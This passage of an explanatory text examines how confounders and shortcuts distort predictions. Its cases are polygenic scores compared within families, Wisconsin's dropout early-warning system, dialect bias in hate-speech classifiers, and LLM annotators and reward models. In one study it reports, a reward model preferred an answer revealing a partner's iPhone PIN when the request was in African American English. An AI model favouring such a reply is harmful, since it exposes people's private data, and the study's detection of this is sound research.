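| Educational attainment, early adulthood | 0.29 | 0.17 | 58% |
| Body mass index, adulthood | 0.39 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Height, adulthood | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |

Height and body mass index are controls. Predictions of these two traits kept 84% of their strength on average across all ages when twins were compared, so comparing twins does not weaken every prediction by half.

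The loss is larger when expressed as variance. Squaring the coefficients for cognitive ability at 25 shows that the polygenic score explains about 9% of the variance between strangers, but only about 2% between twins. The steepest drop was for entering university, perhaps because family money and expectations influence that decision more than they influence exam marks.

### How much socioeconomic status explains

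The researchers then controlled for the family's SES, measured by parents' jobs and qualifications and household income. The average population coefficient for cognitive and educational traits fell from 0.24 to 0.17. The within-family coefficient stayed at 0.13, as expected, because twins share their family's SES. SES therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap between the two coefficients. For school achievement and attainment, it accounted for the whole gap.

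This result does not show that money explains the gap. Lin and colleagues call it "almost tautological", because parents' education is the main component of SES and the score was designed to predict education. SES also correlated at 0.37 with the twins' own education scores, so controlling for it can remove real genetic differences, as it can with brain scans. Testing whether income itself matters would require changing income without changing the parents, such as in a cash-transfer trial.

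### Larger family studies

Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, re-estimated the effects of genetic variants within families, using data from about 178,000 siblings in 19 studies. The associations shrank by 47% for educational attainment, 22% for cognitive ability and 10% for height, with little evidence of any change for body mass index or blood pressure.

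Comparing siblings also removed an apparent biological link between education and body mass. In ordinary GWAS data, variants associated with more schooling tended to be associated with lower body mass (genetic correlation −0.32). Within families, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

Tan and colleagues combined 17 cohorts and added data from parents, which made the estimates more precise. They confirmed the result for education: the variance that common variants could explain fell from about 14% to 7% when they counted only direct effects. But for cognitive performance the two figures were almost identical (18.6% and 18.8%), whereas Howe and colleagues had found a drop from 24% to 14%. Tan and colleagues suggest that variants that software had inferred with low confidence may have distorted the earlier study's results. The evidence of confounding in the weights is therefore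 much firmer for education than for cognitive ability.

Their analysis also helps to tell the causes apart. The kind of assortative mating in the formula above multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the direct effects and the ordinary GWAS effects would still be perfectly correlated. For education, the correlation was only 0.69. Across the genome, 48% of the variance in the ordinary effects was unrelated to the direct effects, compared with 11% for height. Tan and colleagues think the main cause is probably stratification that principal components did not remove. They expect the problem to be smaller for the most strongly associated variants.

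One remedy is to build scores from direct effects alone. Such scores lost little accuracy within families, but the one for education explained only 1.8% of the variance among unrelated people, compared with 5.3% for a score with ordinary weights. Part of that drop comes from removing confounding, and part comes from noise, because direct effects are harder to estimate.

The newest large study uses DNA from Norwegian children and both their parents. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, found that controlling for the parents' DNA weakened the associations between known education variants and test results at age ten by 23%, compared with 11% for height. The 23% drop is about half as large as the one Howe and colleagues found for education, possibly because family circumstances affect how long people stay in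 education more than they affect test results at ten.

Corfield and colleagues also tested whether the score reflects a real effect within families. On average, a child's polygenic score should equal the mean of the parents' scores. But 3,227 children in the top tenth for achievement had polygenic scores for education above their parents' mean, which is hard to explain by stratification or family wealth.

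A direct effect need not be fixed or purely biological. A child who finds reading easy may receive more books and encouragement, which would count as part of the direct effect. The effect can also change with society. *Raising the Floor* (2025) found that in Sweden, the association between the education score and schooling was roughly twice as strong for people born in the 1980s as for those born in the 1920s, both between families and within them.

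### What sibling comparisons can miss

Siblings differ less in their DNA than strangers do, so estimates from families are less precise. In the Norwegian study, controlling for parents made the standard errors 38% larger. Recovering the lost precision would take about 1.9 times as many families (1.38²). Of 26 variants significantly associated with achievement in the ordinary analysis, only one remained significant, partly because the associations themselves were weaker.

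Siblings may also influence each other, a possibility that many family designs ignore, as Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings*. Suppose that a child's own score has an effect δ on her schooling and her brother's score has an effect η, perhaps because he helps with her homework. If the influence is mutual, the difference between them is

Y_1 − Y_2 = (δ − η)(S_1 − S_2)

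so the comparison measures δ − η and understates the direct effect. If siblings instead compete, or one turns away from school because the other excels, η is negative and the comparison overstates it. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* (2022) estimated that one sibling's influence on education is about a tenth of the total genetic association. That is too small to explain a drop of nearly half, although the influence could be stronger between twins.

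Measurement error is another problem for standardised coefficients. Twins are alike, so the real differences between them are small, but their test results contain as much random error as strangers' results do. If 90% of the variance in a test's results is real and 10% is noise, and twins' results correlate at 0.6, then only 75% of the variance in the differences between twins is real. This alone would make the within-family correlation about 9% too low relative to the correlation among strangers. It may explain part of the contrast with height, which is easier to measure accurately than ability.

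### Choosing an embryo

Embryos from the same couple are siblings, so only the within-family coefficient is relevant to choosing between them. Companies already sell polygenic tests for embryos. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, notes that parents can use these tests to select embryos deemed "intelligent". UC Davis cites a 2025 newspaper report of parents paying up to $50,000 for services that include IQ screening.

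The expected gain in a trait, in standard deviations, is roughly

gain = m × 0.71 × β_W

where m is how far the best of several random draws lies above average (1.16 standard deviations for five embryos). The factor of 0.71 reflects the fact that siblings' scores vary less than those of strangers. With the twin study's coefficient of 0.15 for adult cognitive ability, choosing the best of five embryos would raise the expected IQ by about 1.9 points. A company that used the population coefficient of 0.30 would promise 3.7. Even the lower figure assumes that all five embryos could lead to a birth, and the uncertainty in the coefficient gives a range of roughly 1 to 3 points.

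Better scores would change this only slightly. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) describes a newer score that explains 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood. If half of its coefficient persisted within families, the gain would be about 2.1 points. Buyers may have trouble finding out which coefficient a company has used, because companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their services (Live Science, 2026).

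### Comparing strangers

A school predicting which pupils will struggle with reading compares children from different families, so it can use the full population association. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020) reports that differences in an education score correlated with differences in schooling at 0.256 for pairs of strangers but only 0.089 for siblings. If both differences follow a bell curve, the person with the higher score would have more schooling in 58% of pairs of strangers and 53% of sibling pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For body mass index, the corresponding figures are 61% and 59%.

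Lin and colleagues argue that differences between families are a legitimate part of prediction, and object to calling them "bias". They are right about forecasting within the same population, but a school can usually learn about a family's circumstances without a DNA test. In the twin study, the score's average coefficient after controlling for SES was 0.17, or about 3% of the variance. The part of the score that reflects stratification may also fail to predict education in another country, where different regions and groups have the better schools.

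The distinction matters more when a school uses the score to select pupils for an advanced class than when it uses the score to offer help. The score also reflects family background, so if two children are equally able, the one with more educated parents would tend to get the place.

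## School dropout predicted from student records

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a statistical model, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), to predict which students in the state's public middle schools would fail to finish high school on time. DEWS scored students partly on their race, their family's income and the make-up of their school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores separated students by risk, but that a model that used only a student's school and district could identify a group of students nearly as likely to drop out as those DEWS identified.

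Race was one of DEWS's inputs, so the system did not have to infer it from an image. Whether race and school count as shortcuts depends on what people believe the score detects. A state official who wants to know where students drop out can treat race and school as part of the signal, but a counsellor who thinks the score shows which of her own students are in trouble may be relying on a shortcut.

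### Inputs, labels and use

DEWS used more than 40 features. Some described the student, including attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, disability, sex, race and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Others described the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the percentage of non-White students. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide for school staff, DEWS used the school and the demographic attributes to help compare each student with the most similar earlier students.

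Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. The score, from 0 to 100, was supposed to give the percentage of similar students who had graduated within four years of starting high school, so a student who graduated a year late counted as a failure. The department labeled students high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5. It labeled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk.

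Counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders, aged about 14, to look at first. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction likened the system to a car's "check engine" light. About two thirds of school districts looked at the scores at least once a year. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not tell schools how to act on them, or systematically record what schools did.

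Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later outcomes. The AUC was 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. Students labeled high-risk were thus about three times as likely as average to graduate late or not at all, but most still graduated on time.

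### How much individual records add

To find out how much of this accuracy came from students' surroundings, the researchers trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model received only school and district data, including census and school finance figures. The other also received each student's own records. The paper reports that adding these records raised the AUC by 0.082, or 10.2%, and the two AUCs in the table are calculated from those figures.

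| | School and district data | Individual records added |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | about 0.80 | about 0.89 |
| Graduation rate of the 11% at highest predicted risk | 68% | 61% |
| Boys in that 11% | 52.5% | 63% |
| Average attendance in that 11% | 91% | 88% |

Perdomo and colleagues describe the gain from individual records as marginal, since adding them reduced the average squared error by only about 10%. That figure understates the gain, because most of the squared error comes from events that neither model can predict. A similar model in the same paper explained 18% of the variance in graduation. If the full model did about as well, school and district data alone explained about 10%, so individual records nearly doubled the variance explained. Judging by the AUCs, they also reduced the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 20% to 11%.

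The researchers' main argument is that better predictions don't necessarily help schools graduate more students. Suppose that extra help raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless the chance is already above 95%. Helping 1,000 students from either high-risk group would produce 50 more graduates, so the more accurate model would have no advantage.

This depends on help working equally well for everyone. If help instead prevented one failure in eight in each group, it would produce about 49 more graduates per 1,000 students chosen with individual records and about 40 more per 1,000 chosen with school and district data. But Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the second group may respond better to help, because their attendance and test scores are closer to what they need to graduate.

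### High accuracy across schools, low accuracy within them

School data predict graduation well in Wisconsin because poverty and dropout are concentrated in certain schools. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. At these five schools, only about 70% of students graduate on time, more than two thirds are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch.

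A model can use differences between schools to rank students accurately across the state while giving each school little information about its own students. Suppose 95 of 100 students graduate from school A and 50 of 100 from school B. In both schools, 60% of the students who will not graduate have poor attendance, compared with 40% of those who will. A model ranks every student in B as higher risk than any student in A, and within each school ranks students with poor attendance as higher risk than the rest.

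The 55 students who do not graduate and the 145 who do make 7,975 pairs:

- In 50 × 95 = 4,750 pairs, the student who does not graduate attends B and the graduate attends A. The model ranks all of these correctly.
- In 5 × 50 = 250 pairs it is the other way round, and the model ranks all of these wrongly.
- In the other 2,975 pairs both students attend the same school. Attendance gives an AUC of 0.60 here, so these pairs count as 1,785 correct ones.

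The overall AUC is (4,750 + 1,785) / 7,975 = 0.82, but within each school it is 0.60. An official with one extra counsellor to assign would rightly choose school B. A counsellor there with time for 50 students would gain much less from the model. If she saw the 50 with poor attendance, she would reach 30 who were not going to graduate, compared with 25 if she chose at random.

In a state with hundreds of schools, two randomly chosen students rarely attend the same one, so a statewide AUC is based almost entirely on comparisons between students at different schools. Calculating the AUC within each school would be more useful to counsellors because it would hold the school constant, as comparing siblings holds the family constant.

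Perdomo and colleagues do not report this figure, but they found that even the full model gave most students in the same school nearly identical chances of graduating. That suggests the model distinguished poorly between schoolmates but doesn't prove it, because a model that gives one student a 96% chance and another 98% may still rank them correctly. The gain from individual records suggests that the full model did learn something about differences between schoolmates, since the other model already had the school averages.

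The paper overstates how alike schoolmates are. It describes race and lunch eligibility as nearly constant within a school, but a model using school and district data got lunch eligibility wrong for 28% of students, compared with 37.5% for guessing that nobody qualified. Most schools also have similar graduation rates. The rates at the 35th and 85th percentiles differ by only about five percentage points, so knowing a student's school helps most at the few schools where many students drop out.

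### Whether the high-risk label helped

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results does not improve them unless someone acts on the prediction, for example by tutoring the student.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels by comparing students just below and just above each cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. These students have almost the same predicted risk, so which label they receive is close to random. If the label leads to useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off.

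Labeling students high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit and with none. When the researchers doubled the width of the score band they included, the estimate halved to 2.4 points. Labeling students moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These estimates apply only to students near the cut-offs, and students with much lower scores might benefit more or less.

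Randomised trials of other early-warning systems have also found little effect. In a US Department of Education trial with 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades did not change measurably.

### Errors by race and income

DEWS scores generally underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. White students with a score of about 35 graduated 80% of the time, the same rate as non-White students with a score of about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach these White students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for students from low-income families and students with disabilities.

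Among students with the same score, non-White students were less likely to graduate, so DEWS understated the difference between the groups even though race was an input. One would expect the opposite error from a model that relied too heavily on race. The researchers' new models gave fairly accurate probabilities for non-White and low-income students, including the model that received no individual data on race or income, so correcting the scores did not require each student's race.

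Segregation can produce a different inequality, in who gets false alarms. If a model labeled everyone in school B high-risk and nobody in school A, all 50 of B's graduates would get a false alarm and none of A's 95 would. If most Black students attended B and most White students attended A, false alarms would fall mainly on Black students, even if the model never received anyone's race.

The Markup, a technology news organisation, investigated DEWS in April 2023. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that staff lacked proper training in using the labels and that some students found them stigmatising. According to PBS Wisconsin, the department defended DEWS by saying that it used the past to predict the future so that schools could change a student's course.

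Civil-rights lawyers who spoke to García Mathewson questioned whether that justified using race. US law requires the government's use of race to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout may be such an interest, but this defence is weak if the labels do not help. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts it was pausing the system and withdrawing the scores while it considered other tools.

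Schools and colleges that buy a model from a vendor may be able to adjust only its predictions, not its inputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of adjusting predictions on records of 168,550 students at a college in Ontario, Canada. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

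Some of this conflict is unavoidable because, when groups graduate at different rates, no adjustment can make the predicted probabilities accurate for every group while also equalising error rates and the share of each group that the model flags. This limit does not justify an adjustment that directs help to the wrong students.

### Decisions about schools and decisions about students

A state can legitimately use poverty and school characteristics to predict dropout when deciding where to send money or counsellors. It needs to know where many students will need help, and the prediction can be useful even if it does not explain why one student drops out and a classmate does not. Some remedies, such as smaller classes and better buildings, can only go to a whole school. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson that using aggregate data, where they are sufficient,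 also helps protect students' privacy and civil rights.

Using school and district data to choose high-risk students may overlook struggling students in successful schools. In the Wisconsin test data, 10% of students were outside the high-risk group chosen this way, although the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect successful schools to have more staff time for each struggling student. They also caution against applying their results to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

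A prediction based on students' circumstances is misleading when a school has to choose between its own students, for example to decide who gets a tutor. Using it to keep a student out of an advanced class is even worse, as with polygenic scores. Even if a model accurately predicts that students at poor schools drop out more often, it does not show whether tutoring, transport or money would change that.

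Nevada allocates school funding using a score that the software company Infinite Campus calculates for each student from 75 factors, such as grades, attendance and changes of address. The state previously counted students as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price meals, which Education Week (2024) says people widely agreed was not the most precise proxy for need. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reported that the factors originally included race and gender but no longer do. The weights are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how far the remaining factors act as proxies for race and gender.

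The number of students Nevada counts as at risk fell from 288,000 in 2023 to about 63,000 in 2024, because only those with scores in the lowest fifth now qualify. This focuses the money on fewer students but makes funding less stable. In *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE* (May 2026), Educate Nevada Now, which opposes the formula, says that nearly 17,000 students lost at-risk status between one school year and the next. It cites a report to the state's school funding commission, which found that resources swung by nearly 30% under the score, compared with about 10% under a measure based on verified economic disadvantage.

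Part of the instability comes from students' own progress. When extra help improves a student's grades and attendance, her score rises and her school can lose the money that paid for the help. A measure of family poverty predicts an individual's graduation less precisely, but it does not penalise a school for helping its students succeed.

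## Dialect and the detection of offensive language

Classifiers that screen social media for offensive language have flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) about twice as often as other tweets. AAE is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among African Americans but not limited to them. The classifiers learn from labels supplied by people, who often mark harmless AAE as offensive. In the earlier cases, the confounder mostly gave models an easy way to predict correctly labeled outcomes, but here it has also made some of the labels wrong.

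### How researchers label tweets and estimate dialect

To build a classifier, researchers collect tweets, often by searching for slurs and insults, and ask annotators to label each one. The annotators may see only the text, not who wrote it or to whom. The classifier then learns which words and phrases predict the labels.

Twitter accounts do not usually state the user's race, so researchers estimate dialect from word use. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) introduced the standard tool, a model trained on about 60 million tweets matched to census figures on the racial make-up of the places they came from. The model learned which words went with which population, and it estimates the probability that a new tweet is in African American English (AAE) or in "White-aligned" English. The estimate is a rough proxy for race, since many African Americans do not use AAE, or do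 not use it on Twitter. Among people who had reported their race, its correlation with being African American was only 0.21.

### False positives by dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used datasets of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. The first contains 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the second contains about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42 in the first dataset and with the "abusive" label at 0.355 in the second.

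The researchers trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. A false positive is a tweet that the network classified as offensive or abusive although the annotators had not.

| Dataset and label | Dialect | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, "offensive" | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| First, "offensive" | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Second, "abusive" | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
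| Second, "abusive" | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

On the first dataset, the network was more accurate for AAE even though it wrongly flagged almost half (46.3%) of the inoffensive AAE tweets. This was possible because few AAE tweets were inoffensive. The network misclassified only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so at most 12% of AAE tweets (5.7 / 46.3) lacked the offensive label. A null model that labeled every AAE tweet offensive would have been right at least 88% of the time.

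The lopsided labels also explain part of the gap in false positives, because a network trained on them will tend to classify ambiguous AAE tweets as offensive. But they do not show that AAE is more offensive, because the dataset's creators searched for tweets using a list of hate speech terms, some of which are common in everyday AAE.

Sap and colleagues applied the network to tweets that had not been selected for offensiveness. It gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 19% for White-aligned tweets. Among users who had reported their race, the averages were 20% for African Americans and 13.5% for White people. Reading these gaps as errors requires assuming that the average tweet is equally offensive in both dialects, an assumption the researchers state but do not test.

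### Five datasets and two keywords

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern more widely. They trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets from users whose language was strongly Black-aligned or White-aligned. The classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets significantly more often in nine of 11 comparisons and less often in one. The classifier trained on the first of the datasets above, which Davidson had helped to create, labeled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of White-aligned tweets.

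Davidson and colleagues tested whether differences in word choice explained the gap by comparing only tweets that contained a variant of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually. The gap in hate speech reversed, with the classifier applying that label to 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 64% of the White-aligned ones. It labeled nearly all the others offensive, so it flagged over 99% of each group's tweets as either hate speech or offensive.

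This does not mean that the classifier treats the groups equally. The word appeared 15 times as often in Black-aligned tweets, so a rule that flags everyone who uses it mostly flags AAE speakers. The word mediates the effect of dialect on flagging, so holding it constant hides that part of the harm.

The word is also too rare to explain most of the gap. It appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of White-aligned ones. A second keyword the researchers tested, a sexist insult that people also use casually, appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, those tweets would account for only about 3 of the 14 percentage points between the groups. The rest must come from other words or phrases, or from real differences in how often the groups write something offensive.

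### Agreeing with the wrong labels

Suppose annotators label 100 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 100 in other English, and ten in each group are abusive. The annotators catch all 20, but they also mark 30 harmless AAE tweets as abusive because they misread words that are inoffensive in that dialect. A classifier learns to reproduce their labels exactly.

| Tweets | Measure | Against the annotators' labels | Against correct labels |
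|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | Accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| AAE | AUC | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| AAE | False positive rate | 0% | 33% |
| Other | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Other | AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other | False positive rate | 0% | 0% |

The classifier matches the original labels perfectly within each dialect, so stratifying by dialect would not reveal the errors in those labels. It would also match them perfectly on a sample with equal numbers of "abusive" and "harmless" tweets from each dialect, because the same faulty labels are used to select the tweets. Patients at least report their own knee pain, whereas an offensiveness label is a stranger's judgment of the writer.

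The false positive rates in the study by Sap and colleagues are also based on the annotators' labels, so they count only the errors that the network added to those of the annotators. If many of the AAE tweets labeled offensive were harmless, the true rate for AAE tweets was higher than the reported 46%.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier may learn and amplify a link between African American English (AAE) and abuse even from perfect annotations. It proposes adversarial training, which penalises the classifier for retaining information about dialect. This could reduce false alarms, but it cannot teach the classifier which AAE tweets are harmless if the labels do not distinguish them from abusive ones.

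### Relabeling the tweets

One way to find faulty labels is to collect new ones from people who know more about the context. Sap and colleagues selected 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and asked three groups of crowdworkers whether each tweet could offend anyone. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. For AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Counting "maybe" as half a "yes", the average was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in each of the other two.

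The same tweet can therefore receive a different label depending on what the annotator knows about its author. The experiment does not establish which label is right. The informed groups also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may have been following a hint. About three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced.

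Recruiting more Black annotators may not be enough to correct the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' own race did not affect how they rated posts in African American English (AAE), but those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as racist. Labels from annotators who use AAE themselves and can see the surrounding conversation would be a better reference.

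### Rewriting the same sentence

Researchers can also test a model without labels by writing the same message in two dialects and comparing the scores. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the second is an ordinary, harmless way to say the same thing in AAE. Differences in what the two groups talk about cannot explain that gap.

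The reverse design keeps a word and changes how the speaker uses it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes results from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. Four older systems correctly passed only about 18 to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those containing harmless swearing. Swearing for emphasis is common in training data, while friendly uses of a slur are rarer and belong to particular communities.

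Paired tests work only if the two versions mean the same thing. Some words are friendly from one speaker and insulting from another, so no classifier that reads only the text can always judge them correctly. Researchers often produce the African American English version by applying grammatical rules to standard English, and the result can sound unnatural. A lower score for that version might then reflect the awkwardness instead of the dialect.

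### Large language models as moderators and graders

Dialect still shifts the judgments of large language models, though not always in the same direction. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both standard American English and AAE.

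| Judgment | Average change in "yes" answers for AAE (percentage points) | Models that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |

A model that labels African American English (AAE) unprofessional might be predicting the prejudiced reaction of many employers as much as showing prejudice itself. That defence does not work for ratings of toxicity and anger, because the paired messages had the same content. However, the toxicity result comes from only 20 pairs, and Törnberg created the AAE versions by applying features from a list, which may have given them more dialect features than real messages have.

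When Törnberg kept the text the same and changed only the person's name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than those with White names. This is probably because developers have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, which auditors can easily spot, but have paid less attention to dialect. An audit that used only names would therefore miss the larger problem of dialect bias. Checking a model's answers against a small set of human labels is also unlikely to reveal this bias, particularly if the annotators share it.

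There is less evidence on dedicated moderation systems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which audited five commercial services, notes that little research has examined their biases. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current multilingual ones, on harmful messages and harmless lookalikes in 11 languages. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two apart. The study compared languages, not dialects, but it suggests that newer systems still rely too much on the surface features of a message.

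*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the writing style of answers in mathematics, programming and essays, and found that the models penalized informal language most heavily. The study did not test African American English. A teacher may reasonably mark down an informal essay, but the style of a mathematics answer should not change its mark.

### Reward models

Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score possible answers. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, so any bias against a dialect could spread to the chatbot. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers that software had translated into AAE. The models agreed with the original preferences about four percentage points less often than on the untranslated texts, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In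 one case, a model correctly preferred a refusal when someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred an answer that revealed the PIN when the question was in AAE.

All 17 models also scored answers translated into AAE lower than the originals. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of the penalty may therefore have been for clumsy translation. The two results are hard to compare, however, because the human-written texts were mostly tweets and transcribed speech with no prompt, which reward models do not normally score.

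All the models gave higher scores to standard English answers even when the prompt was in AAE. Mire and colleagues treat this as a harm, but they also cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy than a standard English one.

More recent tests confirm that the preference is inconsistent. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, each with the same correct answer. Eight showed a significant difference between dialects, but the effects were small. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and AAE for logic and planning.

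The dialect of a question also affects how well chatbots answer it. In every model family that Yang tested, including GPT-5.5, accuracy was lower on AAE versions of the problems. To check whether any unusual spelling would do the same, Yang gave nine smaller models standard English with scrambled, missing or added letters. These changes, and translations into other languages, lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for AAE. A simple classifier could identify the dialect from the models' internal features with at least 99% accuracy, which shows that the models encode dialect but not that they use it.

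### Depression in Facebook posts

A model can also fail for one group without using race as a shortcut. People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often, and researchers have used this and other language markers to estimate how depressed someone is. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined 868 US Facebook users, half Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and gender. Participants shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms.

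More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among White participants but not among Black participants, even though Black participants used "I" more overall and varied about as much in how often they used it. In the whole sample, 23 groups of words about negative emotions were associated with depression, but five of them, including words about worthlessness and not belonging, were associated with it only among White participants.

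The researchers then trained separate models on similar amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual depression scores.

| Training group | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Race cannot be the shortcut behind the 0.392, because everyone in that training and test data was White. The model appears to have learned markers that do not transfer. It may still have used other shortcuts, because the matching made the Black and White groups similar in age and gender but did not match more depressed people with less depressed ones. If young women reported more symptoms, for example, a model could score well by recognising their posts. The matching also did not cover income, education or region, although Rai and colleagues say it rules out other variables as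 explanations for the racial difference.

Training on Black users did not improve predictions for Black users, so a shortage of Black training data does not explain the gap. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, finds it suspicious that the model trained on Black users did better on White users (0.204) than on Black users (0.126), since models normally do best on people like those in their training data. But with about 434 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.392 and 0.126 is about four standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

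Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the researchers did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that Facebook is a public place, where people who expect prejudice have good reason to hide distress. Wang adds that the researchers' language model, which did no better than their word counts, was not strong, so a better model might find markers it missed.

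The questionnaire may also have measured depression less accurately among Black participants, in which case every model would do worse on them, whatever their posts contained. Comparing private messages with diagnoses from clinical interviews would help separate these explanations.

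## When stratifying, adjusting and matching mislead

Stratified analysis, confound regression and matched evaluation can remove a real signal, create a false one or leave a shortcut in place. In the diagrams below, "poverty → poor sleep" means that poverty causes poor sleep.

Several examples use the partial correlation. This is the correlation between a model's predictions f and a target Y after a linear regression has removed a third variable, Z, from both:

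r(f, Y | Z) = (r_fY − r_fZ × r_YZ) / √((1 − r_fZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation that the product rule predicts if f and Y are related only through Z. In that case the partial correlation is zero.

### Adjusting for a mediator

lead exposure → attention problems → low test scores

Suppose a model detects children's exposure to lead from a brain scan, and lead lowers test scores only by causing attention problems. The predictions correlate with attention problems at 0.5, and attention problems correlate with low scores at 0.5, so the predictions correlate with low scores at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adjusting for attention problems gives a partial correlation of (0.25 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0. A researcher might conclude the model had found nothing, although it had detected a cause of low scores that a city could remove by replacing its water pipes.

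A confounder could produce the same figures:

lead exposure ← poverty → low test scores

If lead at these levels were harmless but more common in poor neighbourhoods, adjusting for poverty would again give zero, and this time zero would be correct. No calculation on the three variables can distinguish the two diagrams, but timing sometimes can, because attention problems that begin after the exposure cannot have caused it.

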